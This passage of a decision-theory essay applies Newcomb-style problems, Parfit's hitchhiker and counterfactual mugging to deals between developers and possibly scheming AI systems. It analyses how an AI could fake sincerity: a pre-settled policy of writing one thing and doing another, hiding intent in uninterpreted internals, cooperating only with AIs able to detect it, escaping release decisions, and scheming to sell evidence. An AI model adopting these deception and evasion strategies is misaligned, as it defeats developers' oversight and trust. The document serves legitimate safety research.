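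Omicron can most easily predict an agent that has a settled way of making such decisions. A detail of the wording or an argument she has just heard may sway someone who is still wavering, so Omicron would have to model much more of her to predict her choice. The same is true of a language model whose answer changes with the phrasing of the question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that models can also give different answers and explanations to the same input. Omicron could then forecast only the probability of each answer.

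### Policies settled in advance

An agent can make itself easier to predict by settling its choice beforehand. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that if you can commit yourself to one-boxing before the prediction, you should. He means a binding commitment, which turns your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything itself. Schwarz holds that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, but that a rational agent might one-box because it has bound itself to do so.

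Commitment theory extends this idea to situations the agent has not foreseen. The agent commits once, as early as it can, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The theory is meant to give the same practical recommendations as FDT without claiming that an act can change the past or that each act is rational when the time comes. It explains the FDT choices that others call strange as loyalty to an earlier plan. The agent still needs logical counterfactuals, or some substitute for them, to work out what depends on its policy.

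Against a text-only predictor, the theory recommends committing to write "one-box" and then take both boxes, because that policy is worth $951,000 in advance, compared with $950,000 for consistent one-boxing. Committing to a policy in advance therefore doesn't make an agent honest. It favours one-boxing only when the agent's reasoning determines what it does, when the penalty for contradicting its statement is large enough, or when the predictor is likely enough to notice the plan.

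A published commitment to one-box has the same limitation if it is only a statement, because the agent can depart from it as easily as from the other texts the predictor reads. The commitment binds the agent only if something else enforces it, such as a program that keeps the second box closed. If the developer lets the predictor inspect that program, the predictor is no longer limited to text. Deals that depend on judging an agent's sincerity have the same problem.

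Settling a policy early can help an agent deceive. An agent that decides on the spot to act against what it writes may have to work out the plan in its private reasoning, where a predictor of that reasoning can find it. If the agent settled long ago on writing "one-box" and taking both, it has no plan left to work out, so d may be close to zero. To detect such a policy, a developer has to compare what the agent writes with what it does over many trials, because its reasoning in any one trial may look entirely honest.

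The timing of the commitment also matters. An agent that commits for CDT's reasons does so to influence forecasts that others have yet to make. If a forecast is based on what the agent was like before it committed, the agent gains nothing, by its own standards, from honouring the commitment. The case for commitment theory treats this as a minor problem for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. It could be a larger problem for AI agents, because developers save and test many versions of a model during training, and a rival may have based its forecast on text from a version that had made no commitment.

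## Parfit's hitchhiker and deals between developers and AI systems

Commitments matter most in deals where one side has to deliver first. Parfit (1984) gives a simple example in *Reasons and Persons*. A driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert. The traveller has no money with him, but he promises to reward her when they reach his home. Nothing can force him to pay once they get there, so she will take him only if she expects him to keep his promise. He cannot lie convincingly and never does what he knows will be worse for him, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert.

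In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers to rescue a traveller from the desert for $1,000, to be paid in town. Being rescued is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000 to the traveller. Once in town, a CDT agent keeps his money, because paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent one-boxes in the standard Newcomb problem, but he also refuses to pay here, because he is certain he is in town whether or not he pays. Either agent would have willingly committed himself to paying while still in the desert, but if he had no way to do so, the driver probably left him there.

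A UDT agent compares policies using the beliefs he held before the rescue. Paying if rescued is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 to him, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so he pays.

### Forgetting that one is safe

FDT gives the same answer only if the agent disregards the fact that he is already in town. *Operationalizing FDT* explains why. In the graphs that CDT uses, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent cannot have observed any of it. In the paper's graph of logical dependencies, the agent's output, "pay" or "refuse", determines whether he gets to town. Being in town is therefore downstream of the decision he is about to make, and he has already observed it.

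If he keeps that observation, setting the output to "refuse" leaves him in town with his money, so he refuses. If he first forgets every fact downstream of his output, setting it to "refuse" means the driver left him in the desert. The essay values the rescue at 1,000 and the payment at 1, and assumes a perfect driver, so paying is worth 999, refusing is worth nothing, and he pays. Forgetting makes the difference, because a variant of EDT that forgets the same facts also pays without cutting any arrows in the graph, while a variant of FDT that cuts the arrows without forgetting refuses.

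An agent who pays in town is paying for something he already has. The essay acknowledges that some people will reject its analysis for this reason and say he should pay only if he committed to it beforehand. A defender of FDT can reply that the driver was predicting this very choice. If he would find the objection convincing once in town, she had good reason to leave him behind.

### How well the driver must read the traveller

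Let V be the value of rescue and c the price. The driver rescues a traveller who will pay with probability a, and one who won't with probability b. As a policy, paying is worth a(V − c) and refusing is worth bV, so paying is better when

a(V − c) > bV

(a − b)V > ac

If the driver is right equally often about both kinds of traveller, a is R and b is 1 − R, and the condition becomes

R > V/(2V − c)

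| Value of rescue | Hit rate needed | Ratio a/b needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the price | 0.50025 | 1.001 |
| 3 times the price | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times the price | 0.75 | 3 |

The first threshold is the same as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because in both problems the agent gives something up only after seeing that the predictor has treated it well. A traveller whom the driver leaves behind pays nothing, so the formula multiplies the price by a.

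The last column comes from writing the condition as a/b > V/(V − c). For a given V and c, whether to pay depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the difference between them can mislead. If rescue is worth three times the price, the ratio must exceed 1.5. A wary driver who rescues 2% of payers and 1% of refusers gives travellers enough reason to pay, since the ratio is 2. A trusting driver who rescues 90% of payers and 70% of refusers does not, since the ratio is about 1.29, although her discrimination is 0.2 and the wary driver's is 0.01.

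An FDT agent counts only what the driver learns about his decision procedure. Suppose she tracks the procedure with probability q and otherwise rescues him with probability f. He should pay when

q(V − c) > (1 − q)fc

In Newcomb's problem f cancelled out, but here it remains, because a driver who often rescues people she cannot read will often rescue people who then refuse to pay. If she never rescues people she cannot read, the FDT agent pays at any q above zero. If she always rescues them and rescue is worth three times the price, the agent pays only if q is above one third. If she judges only by the traveller's clothes, q is zero and the agent refuses.

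In practice, a driver who reads the traveller's face is judging what he expects to do, so her accuracy also depends on how well he can predict his own choice. The two kinds of error combine as they did for the text-only predictor. If he predicts his choice correctly 70% of the time and she reads his expectation correctly 90% of the time, she predicts his choice correctly 66% of the time. That is enough if rescue is worth three times the price, but not if it is worth 1.5 times. This is a problem for language models, whose general descriptions of their own behaviour were almost uninformative in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. Even a perfect reading of such a model's self-predictions might reveal little about what it would do.

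### Gauthier's translucent agents

Long before FDT, David Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) how readable people must be before it is in their interest to be trustworthy. He was answering the Fool in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes's answer was a sovereign powerful enough to enforce agreements, but Gauthier wanted people to keep them without one (Uzan-Milofsky, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, 2006).

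Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever that is better for her. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with people she takes to be constrained as well. Parfit (2001) pointed out that an agent would do even better by appearing trustworthy and cheating whenever that benefited her. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

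His calculation concerns pairs of people who can each cooperate or cheat. Set the payoff for cheating a cooperator at 1 and for being the victim at 0. Let C be the payoff when both cooperate and D the lower payoff when neither does. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, e the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A constrained maximiser expects

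D + rm(C − D) − (1 − r)eD

and a straightforward one expects

D + re(1 − D)

Being constrained is therefore better when

m/e > (1 − D)/(C − D) + (1 − r)D/[r(C − D)]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what two cooperators gain. The second covers losses to cheats, which grow as constrained maximisers become rarer. If C is 2/3 and D is 1/3, the right-hand side equals 1 + 1/r. So m must be more than 3 times e if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 11 times e if a tenth are.

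Gauthier's ratio is closely related to the driver's. Suppose people recognise a constrained maximiser with probability a, and mistake a straightforward one for a constrained one with probability b. Two constrained maximisers must both judge correctly to cooperate, so m is a × a. A cheat must recognise her victim and fool her, so e is a × b. Then m/e equals a/b. If people judged both types correctly at the same rate, that rate would have to exceed 0.75 in the first population and about 0.92 in the second.

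Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation and for limits on how translucent people can be. He still found the argument defective, because it seems to apply only to one person joining a population whose other members follow fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can take r as given. A developer whose model is widely used cannot take r as given either, because retraining the model changes r.

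Philosophers also disagree about whether it is rational to act on the disposition once someone has it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the best results anyone can get in practice, and that it is then rational to act on it. Parfit rejected the second step because he thought it could be rational to make oneself into someone who later acts irrationally. FDT doesn't need this step because it evaluates the payment directly, as the action the driver predicted. But unlike Gauthier's arithmetic, this evaluation requires logical counterfactuals.

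Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone can change people's natural tendency to follow their own interest when it conflicts with an agreement. A developer could instead try to train an AI system to keep agreements in such cases, but anyone who deals with the system would still have to judge whether the training had worked.

### When the AI system has to pay later

A developer might offer an AI system something now in return for cooperation later. In an extreme case, it might release a powerful system that doesn't share human goals, on condition that the system leaves people a share of whatever it comes to control. The AI system is then in the traveller's position and the developer in the driver's. Rearranging the earlier condition gives the largest share of the benefit that an FDT agent has reason to hand over, assuming that a and b differ only because the developer can read its procedure:

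c/V < 1 − b/a

If the developer releases 90% of sincere systems and 10% of insincere ones, the agent has reason to hand over any share up to 89%. If the figures are 50% and 49.5%, the limit is 1%.

Someone who accepts FDT can still expect such deals to fail. Suppose the system offers half the universe, and the developer thinks it is 50% likely to keep its word. An expected quarter of the universe may look better than what the next system would leave. But if the developer is only guessing, insincere systems get out as often as sincere ones, so a equals b. The system then gains by keeping everything, and if it reasons this way, the chance that it will keep its word is close to zero, however sincere it looked. Handing over half is worthwhile for the system only if a is more than twice b. If the developer is equally accurate about sincere and insincere systems, that accuracy must be above two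 thirds.

On this pessimistic view, developers are unlikely to reach such a ratio against a system that wants to deceive them. The system has a reason to make itself easy to read, but a stronger reason to look sincere when it is not. It could hide something in a part of its workings that people don't understand but a more capable AI would, then keep its bargains with AIs that could find what it hid and cheat everyone else. Developers who understood a mind well enough to rule this out could probably build one that shared their goals, and would then have no need to bargain.

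This last point is weaker for small promises. By the formula, handing over 1% would be worthwhile at a ratio of only 1.02, and reaching that ratio should require much less insight than building a safe mind from scratch. But the ratio has to hold for systems that are trying to defeat the test, and a developer who measured it on cooperative systems could badly overestimate it.

The developer's permission also has to make a difference. Suppose a system that the developer refuses to release can escape anyway with probability k. The limit becomes

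c/V < (1 − k)(1 − b/a)

With the 90% and 10% figures, the agent has reason to hand over at most 88% if k is 0.01, but only 9% if k is 0.9. The pessimistic argument is about systems that could easily hack their way out. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is mainly about weaker schemers (AIs that secretly work towards goals their developers did not intend), whose chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which systems a developer would be dealing with.

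### When the developer has to pay later

In Redwood Research's main example, the AI system helps first by demonstrating that it is misaligned, stopping its sabotage of safety research or revealing security flaws it knows about. In return, the developer donates to a foundation that serves the system's interests, and the foundation holds most of the money until people can check whether the system kept its word. If the developer has only promised to donate, it is in the traveller's position because it has already received help worth V and still has to pay c. The AI system has to judge whether the developer will pay.

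The AI system is badly placed to judge whether an offer is real, because developers control what it sees and remembers, and researchers often test models with invented situations. If it accepts real and fake offers equally often, a equals b. The pessimistic argument then applies with the roles reversed, and a developer who cared only about the payoff would not pay.

A higher payment can make up for some distrust. Let h be the system's probability that the developer will pay, and L what the system loses by helping. L may be large, because a developer who learns that a model is misaligned may retrain it or withdraw it from use. If a payment that costs the developer c is also worth c to the system, the system should accept when hc > L. The table shows what this requires when the help is worth 100 to the developer and L is 10.

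| Probability that the developer pays (h) | Payment must exceed | Ratio a/b at which paying that sum breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 83 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | no ratio is enough |

As an AI's trust in the developer falls, the developer has to offer more, and a larger promise is more tempting to break. Redwood Research similarly warns that implausibly high offers may reduce credibility. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats each side's gains and credibility as factors that roughly multiply, so a generous offer can offset low trust only while there are enough gains to share.

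Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a small deal of this kind with Claude 3 Opus. They gave it a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. The money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections directly to Fish, who works on model welfare. For this one model and offer, *a* was therefore above 0.75. The result gives no estimate of *b* because there was no matching set of fake offers.

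### Making offers easier to believe

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers how past experiments affect the record that later systems will see. He thinks the Claude deal set a good precedent because the researchers kept their main promises, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In an earlier experiment with "sleeper agents", which are models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears, the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed, and he recommends against repeating this.

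Finnveden makes three proposals. Developers should not deceive AI systems about the kinds of deal they may one day want to offer honestly. They should choose a marker, an "honesty string", and never lie to a system when the marker is present. They should compensate systems that are harmed by helping, especially if someone deceived those systems.

The marker could make a large difference. Suppose that only one in 20 of the offers a system sees is real, and that it has no other way to tell them apart. Without the marker, it should think an offer 5% likely to be real. If the marker accompanies 90% of real offers and 1% of fake ones, seeing it should raise that estimate to 83%. If the system accepts only marked offers, a is 0.9 and b is 0.01. Compensation instead reduces the loss from believing a fake offer. A system that trusted the developer to cover that loss could accept without first working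 out whether the offer was real. Finnveden accepts that a company would have to cap the compensation it promised.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated administrators may use the markers. The company removes the markers from outside users' messages, logs every authorised use and publishes a quarterly report. False statements may appear beside the markers in a model's early training text, since people will discuss the markers online. The company may also test some models with lies between the markers, but only after training those models to expect it. If a model does not know about the policy, researchers may still place it in invented situations, but may not falsely offer to cooperate with it.

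An AI system cannot easily check a marker for itself, because it would need outside tools, whose results the company could fake. Forethought and Finnveden hope that public discussion of the policy will provide better evidence, since years of it would be hard to fake convincingly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a system working on AI research inside a company would know how hard particular kinds of evidence are to fake. But researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. The taxonomy therefore suggests that developers consider stopping some of this research, although that would limit safety testing, which also uses implanted false beliefs.

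### Legal commitments and later checks

Legal enforcement reduces the need to predict dispositions. If a developer that defaults loses an amount F with probability g, even a CDT developer pays when gF exceeds c. But AI systems are not legal persons and cannot sue. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks they should be able to own property and make contracts. Redwood Research's foundation is a way around the problem under existing law. Once the developer has handed over the money, the system has to rely more on the trustees than on the company. Redwood Research expects that binding the trustees by law could be hard, and would also choose them for their commitment to the task. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people might be slow to defend an AI system's property if someone seized it, and favours payments that the system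 can verify and use immediately.

The developer also needs to know whether the system has kept its side. Redwood Research hopes that better interpretability tools will eventually show, from saved records and a copy of the model, whether it sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. Suppose these tools would catch a cheating system with probability d and wrongly accuse an honest one with probability e, and that people are still able and willing to pay with probability h. If cheating would gain the system G, it should keep its word when

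h(d − e)c > G

With h = 0.5, d = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the payment must be about 2.9 times what the system could gain by cheating. A CDT agent would reach the same conclusion, because its present conduct affects whether it later receives the money. But the value of d is a guess about future tools, and a system that cares little about the distant future has no reason to wait for the payment. The deal also gives the system a stake in people remaining in control, since h depends on that.

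*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* finds a tension in relying on such checks. A system needs to know a lot about AI research to be confident that an offer is real. But a system with that knowledge probably also knows which parts of its work its overseers cannot check. d is zero for any work it thinks they will never be able to check.

The amount of trust needed also depends on what the developer is buying. One copy of a model can supply evidence of misalignment in a single conversation. Useful work may require many copies to keep to the deal, and a promise not to seize control works only if nearly all of them keep it for a long time. The taxonomy is therefore most optimistic about buying evidence that developers can verify at once. If they also pay at once, neither side has to forecast much about the other. But Transformer notes that if a developer pays $5,000 for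 each piece of evidence of past scheming, a system might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

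## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a reward that is no longer possible

In counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay although it has received nothing and never will, whereas Parfit's hitchhiker pays for a rescue he has already received. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent has seen the coin land heads and will never meet the predictor again. The original version, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), swaps heads and tails, and the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it has had no chance to commit to paying.

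CDT and EDT agents keep their money. They reason from what they have observed, and once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and gains them nothing, however accurate the predictor is. A UDT agent compares the policies by their expected value before the toss. If the predictor is perfect, paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the UDT agent pays.

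The other two agents would have agreed with it earlier. Suppose the predictor scans the agent, tosses the coin, and bases its forecast on the scan. The table shows whether each agent would bind itself to paying if it had the chance.

| When the offer comes | CDT agent | EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| After the scan, before the toss | declines | accepts | accepts |
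| After the coin lands heads | declines | declines | pays anyway |

After the scan, a CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed, so a binding promise would cost it $50 on average and gain it nothing. An EDT agent still treats its promise as evidence about the forecast until the coin flip rules out the reward.

### The accuracy required

Let c be the payment and V the reward. The predictor forecasts payment with probability a for an agent that would pay and b for one that would not. Before the toss, paying is worth ½aV − ½c and refusing is worth ½bV, so paying is the better policy when

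a − b > c/V

Here c/V is 0.01. If the predictor is equally accurate about agents that pay and agents that refuse, its accuracy R must exceed 0.505 for paying to have the higher expected value. When R is 0.51, the expected value before the coin toss is $2,500 for an agent that pays and $2,450 for one that refuses.

The condition has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, rather than in Parfit's hitchhiker, because this predictor asks for the money whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of what it predicted.

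FDT as published also pays, because the agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe does not condition on what it has seen. Changing its output for "heads" changes the forecast made when the coin lands tails, and the agent considers both outcomes. It pays if the dependence q exceeds 0.01, and the version that chooses whole policies gives the same answer. A version that ignores only observations that depend on its output would pay the driver in the desert but refuse here, because the coin doesn't depend on what the agent decides. To pay here, it would have to ignore the coin as well. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the verdict of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory as undefined.

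Even a CDT agent pays in two situations. In the first, the game will be repeated and the predictor learns from each round, so paying now may improve a later forecast. With one more round to come, the improvement is worth $100 if the chance of a favourable forecast rises by two percentage points. In the second, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and tells the copy that the coin landed heads. An agent that cares about the real agent's winnings should then pay, as in Newcomb's problem, if its chance of being the copy is above a threshold, here 1 in 101.

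### Who gains from the payment

Without the copy and the later rounds, an agent that pays the $100 gets nothing in return. *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts this with problems in which an agent benefits from choosing as its earlier self would have chosen. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes exists, so the case for paying depends entirely on the agent's prior.

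Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument that agents should choose policies. An agent that chooses a policy can always do what an agent that conditions on its observations would do, but the reverse is not true, so the policy-choosing agent does better wherever the two differ. But "better" here means better on average, as judged before the observation. Someone who refuses to pay thinks this average stopped mattering when the coin landed, and the argument gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

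A symmetrical version of the game slightly strengthens the case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 and one that always refuses ends up with nothing, so the policy of paying now does better however the coin lands. But paying on heads still does not earn the reward on heads, which depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

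*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure, but in which nobody proposes a bet. Alice draws a high or a low card and wants to keep a high one secret from Bob. She loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives to her card being high. If she shows every low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p stays at ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent holding a low card therefore hides it and loses 25 cents that it could have saved by showing it.

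If Bob guesses which of the two policies Alice follows and acts on the guess with full confidence, hiding is better for her only when he guesses right more than 7/9 of the time, or about 78%. This threshold is much higher than the mugger's because Alice can save only 75 cents on a high card, and she loses a whole dollar if she hides a low card and Bob misjudges her.

### What the prior has to contain

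The threshold of 0.505 assumes that the agent's prior contains only the one honest predictor. A more realistic prior also includes frauds, who always claim that the coin landed heads and never pay anyone. If the agent cannot tell them apart and its prior gives frauds k times the weight of genuine predictors, paying is better when

a − b > 0.01 × (1 + 2k)

The 2 appears because a fraud asks for money every time, while a genuine predictor asks only half the time. With ten frauds to each genuine predictor, the hit rate must exceed 0.605 for paying to be worthwhile. With fifty, paying is not worthwhile even if the genuine predictor is perfect.

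Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed an anti-mugger that gives $10,000 to agents it predicts would refuse the mugger, without asking them for anything or offering them a choice. A UDT agent facing the mugger can see that it isn't facing the anti-mugger, but it still takes the anti-mugger into account because it evaluates its policy by its prior. Whether it would pay the mugger determines whether the anti-mugger would give it the $10,000.

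Let m and n be the prior probabilities of meeting the mugger and the anti-mugger, and suppose both predict equally well. Paying gains m × ½ × [(a − b)V − c] from the first and forgoes n × (a − b)V from the second. It is the better policy when

n/m < ½ − c/[2(a − b)V]

| Hit rate of both | Highest n/m at which UDT pays | Anti-mugger's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.51 | 0.25 | 20% |
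| 0.6 | 0.475 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.495 | 33% |

Raising both predictors' hit rates from 60% to 100% moves the limit by about one percentage point. A change in the prior that raises the anti-mugger's share from 30% to 35% reverses the verdict at either hit rate. Only the ratio of their probabilities matters, so an agent that thinks both beings are extremely unlikely must still decide which is more likely.

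A contributor to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are likelier than anti-muggers. Some such priors halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, and a description of the anti-mugger has to include the mugger's game as well as the anti-mugger's own rule. One extra bit would give an anti-mugger-to-mugger ratio of 0.5, which is slightly too high for the agent to pay. Two extra bits would give 0.25, and the agent would pay. Someone else in the thread objects that thought experiments exist to isolate one feature of a theory, so if anti-muggers were likelier, we should change the example. That is fair for comparing theories, but an agent that has to act cannot choose what else its prior contains.

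*In defense of open-minded UDT* extends the argument to worlds ruled by lizards who reward agents for updating on what they see. The lizards' rule needn't mention muggers, so the argument from complexity has less force against them. Critics reply that worlds rewarding the opposite may cancel these out, or that a reasonable prior would give all such worlds little weight. The essay's defender accepts that the original claim was too strong but doubts that everything cancels. An ordinary Bayesian agent may also start with odd gods in its prior, but it can drop them as evidence accumulates. A UDT agent keeps counting worlds it has good evidence it does not live in, whenever its policy here affects what happens there.

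### When the coin is a mathematical fact

In the logical version, the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if, say, the millionth digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd. An agent that can't work out the digit is in much the same position as in the coin version. A stronger agent can calculate that the digit is even, so it knows that the world in which it would have collected the reward was never possible.

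*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that the stronger agent may still have to pay. An AI that cannot compute the digit might have to write a program that can, and send it to face the predictor on the AI's behalf. Since the program's only decision is whether to pay when asked, writing it amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would take this bet writes a program that pays even when the answer is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

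*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which reports work with Paul Christiano at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that an agent inherit a "logical prior" from creators who were too weak to do the calculation. The agent can still do arithmetic, because it uses the prior to choose a program to run, and that program may calculate. If the agent is offered an even bet of $100 on the digit, the best program works out the digit and bets on it. This gains $100 for certain, while betting without calculating gains nothing on average. If the agent faces the mugger, the best program is one that pays.

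The difficulty is to say how weak the imagined creators should be. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives the example of a mugging that turns on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. Suppose the predictor picks a random 100-digit number, asks for $100 if it is composite, and would have paid $10,000 if it were prime. If the agent gives "composite" a probability e, it should pay when

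a − b > 0.01 × e/(1 − e)

The number turns out to be composite, but not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | a − b needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its length | 1 in 230 | no predictor is good enough |
| Also that it is odd | 1 in 115 | no predictor is good enough |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1 in 77 | 0.76 |
| Also that 5 does not divide it | 1 in 61 | 0.60 |
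| A full test of primality | 0 | no predictor is good enough |

The verdict against a perfect predictor changes twice as the agent uses more mathematics, and UDT does not specify which row is the right place to stop. An agent that disregarded still more mathematics might not understand the game it was playing. Logical induction makes the choice explicit but does not settle it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a logical inductor gives each arithmetical sentence a price on each day, as if it were a stock, while a slow process of proof reveals more theorems. The agent could choose its policy using the prices on some early day, but those prices are poor guides to anything if the day is too early and already reflect the answer if it is too late.

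The agent also has to consider how the predictor chose the statement that its reward depends on. If the predictor searches for complicated statements that are false and offers rewards only if they are true, it will never give a reward, so no agent should pay it.

Some doubt that the logical version makes sense. With a coin, the predictor can ask what the agent would do if shown heads. But if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, and there seems to be no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. One suggested fix is for the predictor to assume, falsely, that the digit is even, and then favour whichever answer has the shorter proof from that assumption. Without some such rule, a, b and the threshold have no definite values.

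### Soto's trade-off

Choosing how much mathematics to disregard is one instance of a wider problem. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every piece of information forces an agent to choose between the benefit of using it and the benefit of cooperation among its possible selves. Decision theory has well-understood guarantees that information about the world is worth acquiring, at least for an agent whose options and values are fixed, as London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. But if the agent lets its choices depend on the digit of pi, its possible selves in the "even" and "odd" worlds stop acting together, and it loses whatever their cooperation would have gained.

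Soto argues that an agent can't learn everything first and decide afterwards which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned. An agent that knew in advance which situations call for the digit could use it in those and ignore it in the rest, as the workshop's agent does with bets and muggings, but agents usually don't know this. Similarly, *Embedded Agency* says that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

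Between updating on everything and updating on nothing, Soto therefore sees a large range of partly updateless theories. They form a lattice and not a single scale, since one agent may disregard coins but not proofs and another the reverse. For one mugging, though, a single number can show what is at stake. Let an agent that has seen heads value a dollar on the tails side at s dollars of its own. It pays when

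a − b > 0.01/s

When s is 1, this threshold is the same as UDT's. When s is 0.02, the predictor's accuracy must exceed 75%, and when s is 0.01 or less, no predictor is accurate enough.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent still learns. It responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it should have no need to stay ignorant. Soto accepts this description but says the problem remains, because the agent must still decide, before it knows much, which of its future actions to let depend on which information. Different priors will lead to different decisions, some of them disastrous, and the same pressure can push rivals to commit too early. Yudkowsky's reply does show that an updateless agent need not avoid information, but it assumes the agent's past self had wishes worth following in situations it never imagined.

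Another reader would distinguish observation from calculation, so that the agent ignores how the coin landed but accepts every result of its own thinking. This agent pays in the ordinary mugging, refuses in the logical one, and never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that the distinction is sharp, or that other agents would respect it, and expects problems structured like the logical mugging to be common in bargaining. The reader accepts losing in such cases in exchange for a theory that behaves sensibly elsewhere. The size of the loss depends on how often these cases occur, and neither side has an estimate of that.

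A third objection is that agents who refuse to pay need not be inconsistent. What philosophers call a "sophisticated" chooser foresees what she will do later and plans around it. She knows she won't pay, so she never plans to and never breaks a plan. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency as it is usually worded. But before the toss, she would still turn herself into an agent that pays if she could, and Soto objects that the chooser's theory needs such commitments to do well by its own standard.

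### What an AI agent would have to know about its developers

A developer could set up this case by drawing lots between two models. The developer asks the loser to give up one hour of computing time, and gives the winner 100 hours if the developer predicts that the winner would have given up the hour had it lost. The ratio of the stakes is again 100 to 1, so a UDT agent that loses the draw gives up the hour if a − b exceeds 0.01.

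The loser would need to know a and b for agents like itself, because an average across all agents could be wrong for them. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* notes that real predictors are unlikely to succeed equally with every algorithm, and that someone who has an agent's source code still won't know exactly what it will observe. The developer would also have trouble measuring a and b, because a winner never faces the choice the developer predicted. The developer would have to record a forecast for both models before each draw, then compare the forecast for each loser with what it did.

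The model would also need information about how the developer makes its forecasts. Even a CDT agent has reason to give up the hour if it may be a copy the developer is running to make the forecast, or if its answer could affect later draws or its training. The theories give different verdicts only when the developer predicts by some other method, such as reading the model's internal states, and nothing later depends on the loser's answer.

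Finally, the model would need some idea of what other developers reward. Developers who train models to refuse requests for money backed by stories nobody can check are real-world examples of anti-muggers. If their rewards are as large and their forecasts as good, a UDT agent that cannot tell the two situations apart should refuse once it assigns them about half the prior probability of the developer who draws lots. For a model deployed today, their probability is surely much higher than that.

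## Blackmail by a rival, and the Bomb case

Being willing to pay helps an updateless agent on average in counterfactual mugging, but it can hurt the agent against a blackmailer who forecasts its response. Suppose a rival company's system has copied confidential files from the business that an AI agent works for. Publishing them would cost the business $10,000, and the rival can demand $1,000 to keep them private. A refused demand earns the rival nothing and may bring in the police, so the rival forecasts the agent's answer and makes the demand only if it expects payment. If the agent refuses the demand, the rival publishes the files.

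Once the demand arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $10,000. FDT and UDT agents also consider how their policy affects the chance of receiving a demand. These agents refuse, even after receiving one, if the rival's forecasts are accurate enough.

### How good the forecast must be

Let D be the damage, p the payment and R the rival's hit rate. An agent whose policy is to pay receives a demand with probability R, so it loses Rp on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse receives one only when the rival misjudges it, and loses (1 − R)D on average. Refusing is the better policy when

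(1 − R)D < Rp

R > D/(D + p)

When the damage is ten times the payment, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. At a hit rate of 0.95, the business loses an average of $950 if its agent pays and $500 if its agent refuses. At 0.9, it loses an average of $900 if the agent pays and $1,000 if the agent refuses. A CDT agent can make the same calculation, so it would pay up to $450 to bind itself to refuse before a rival with a hit rate of 0.95 made its forecast.

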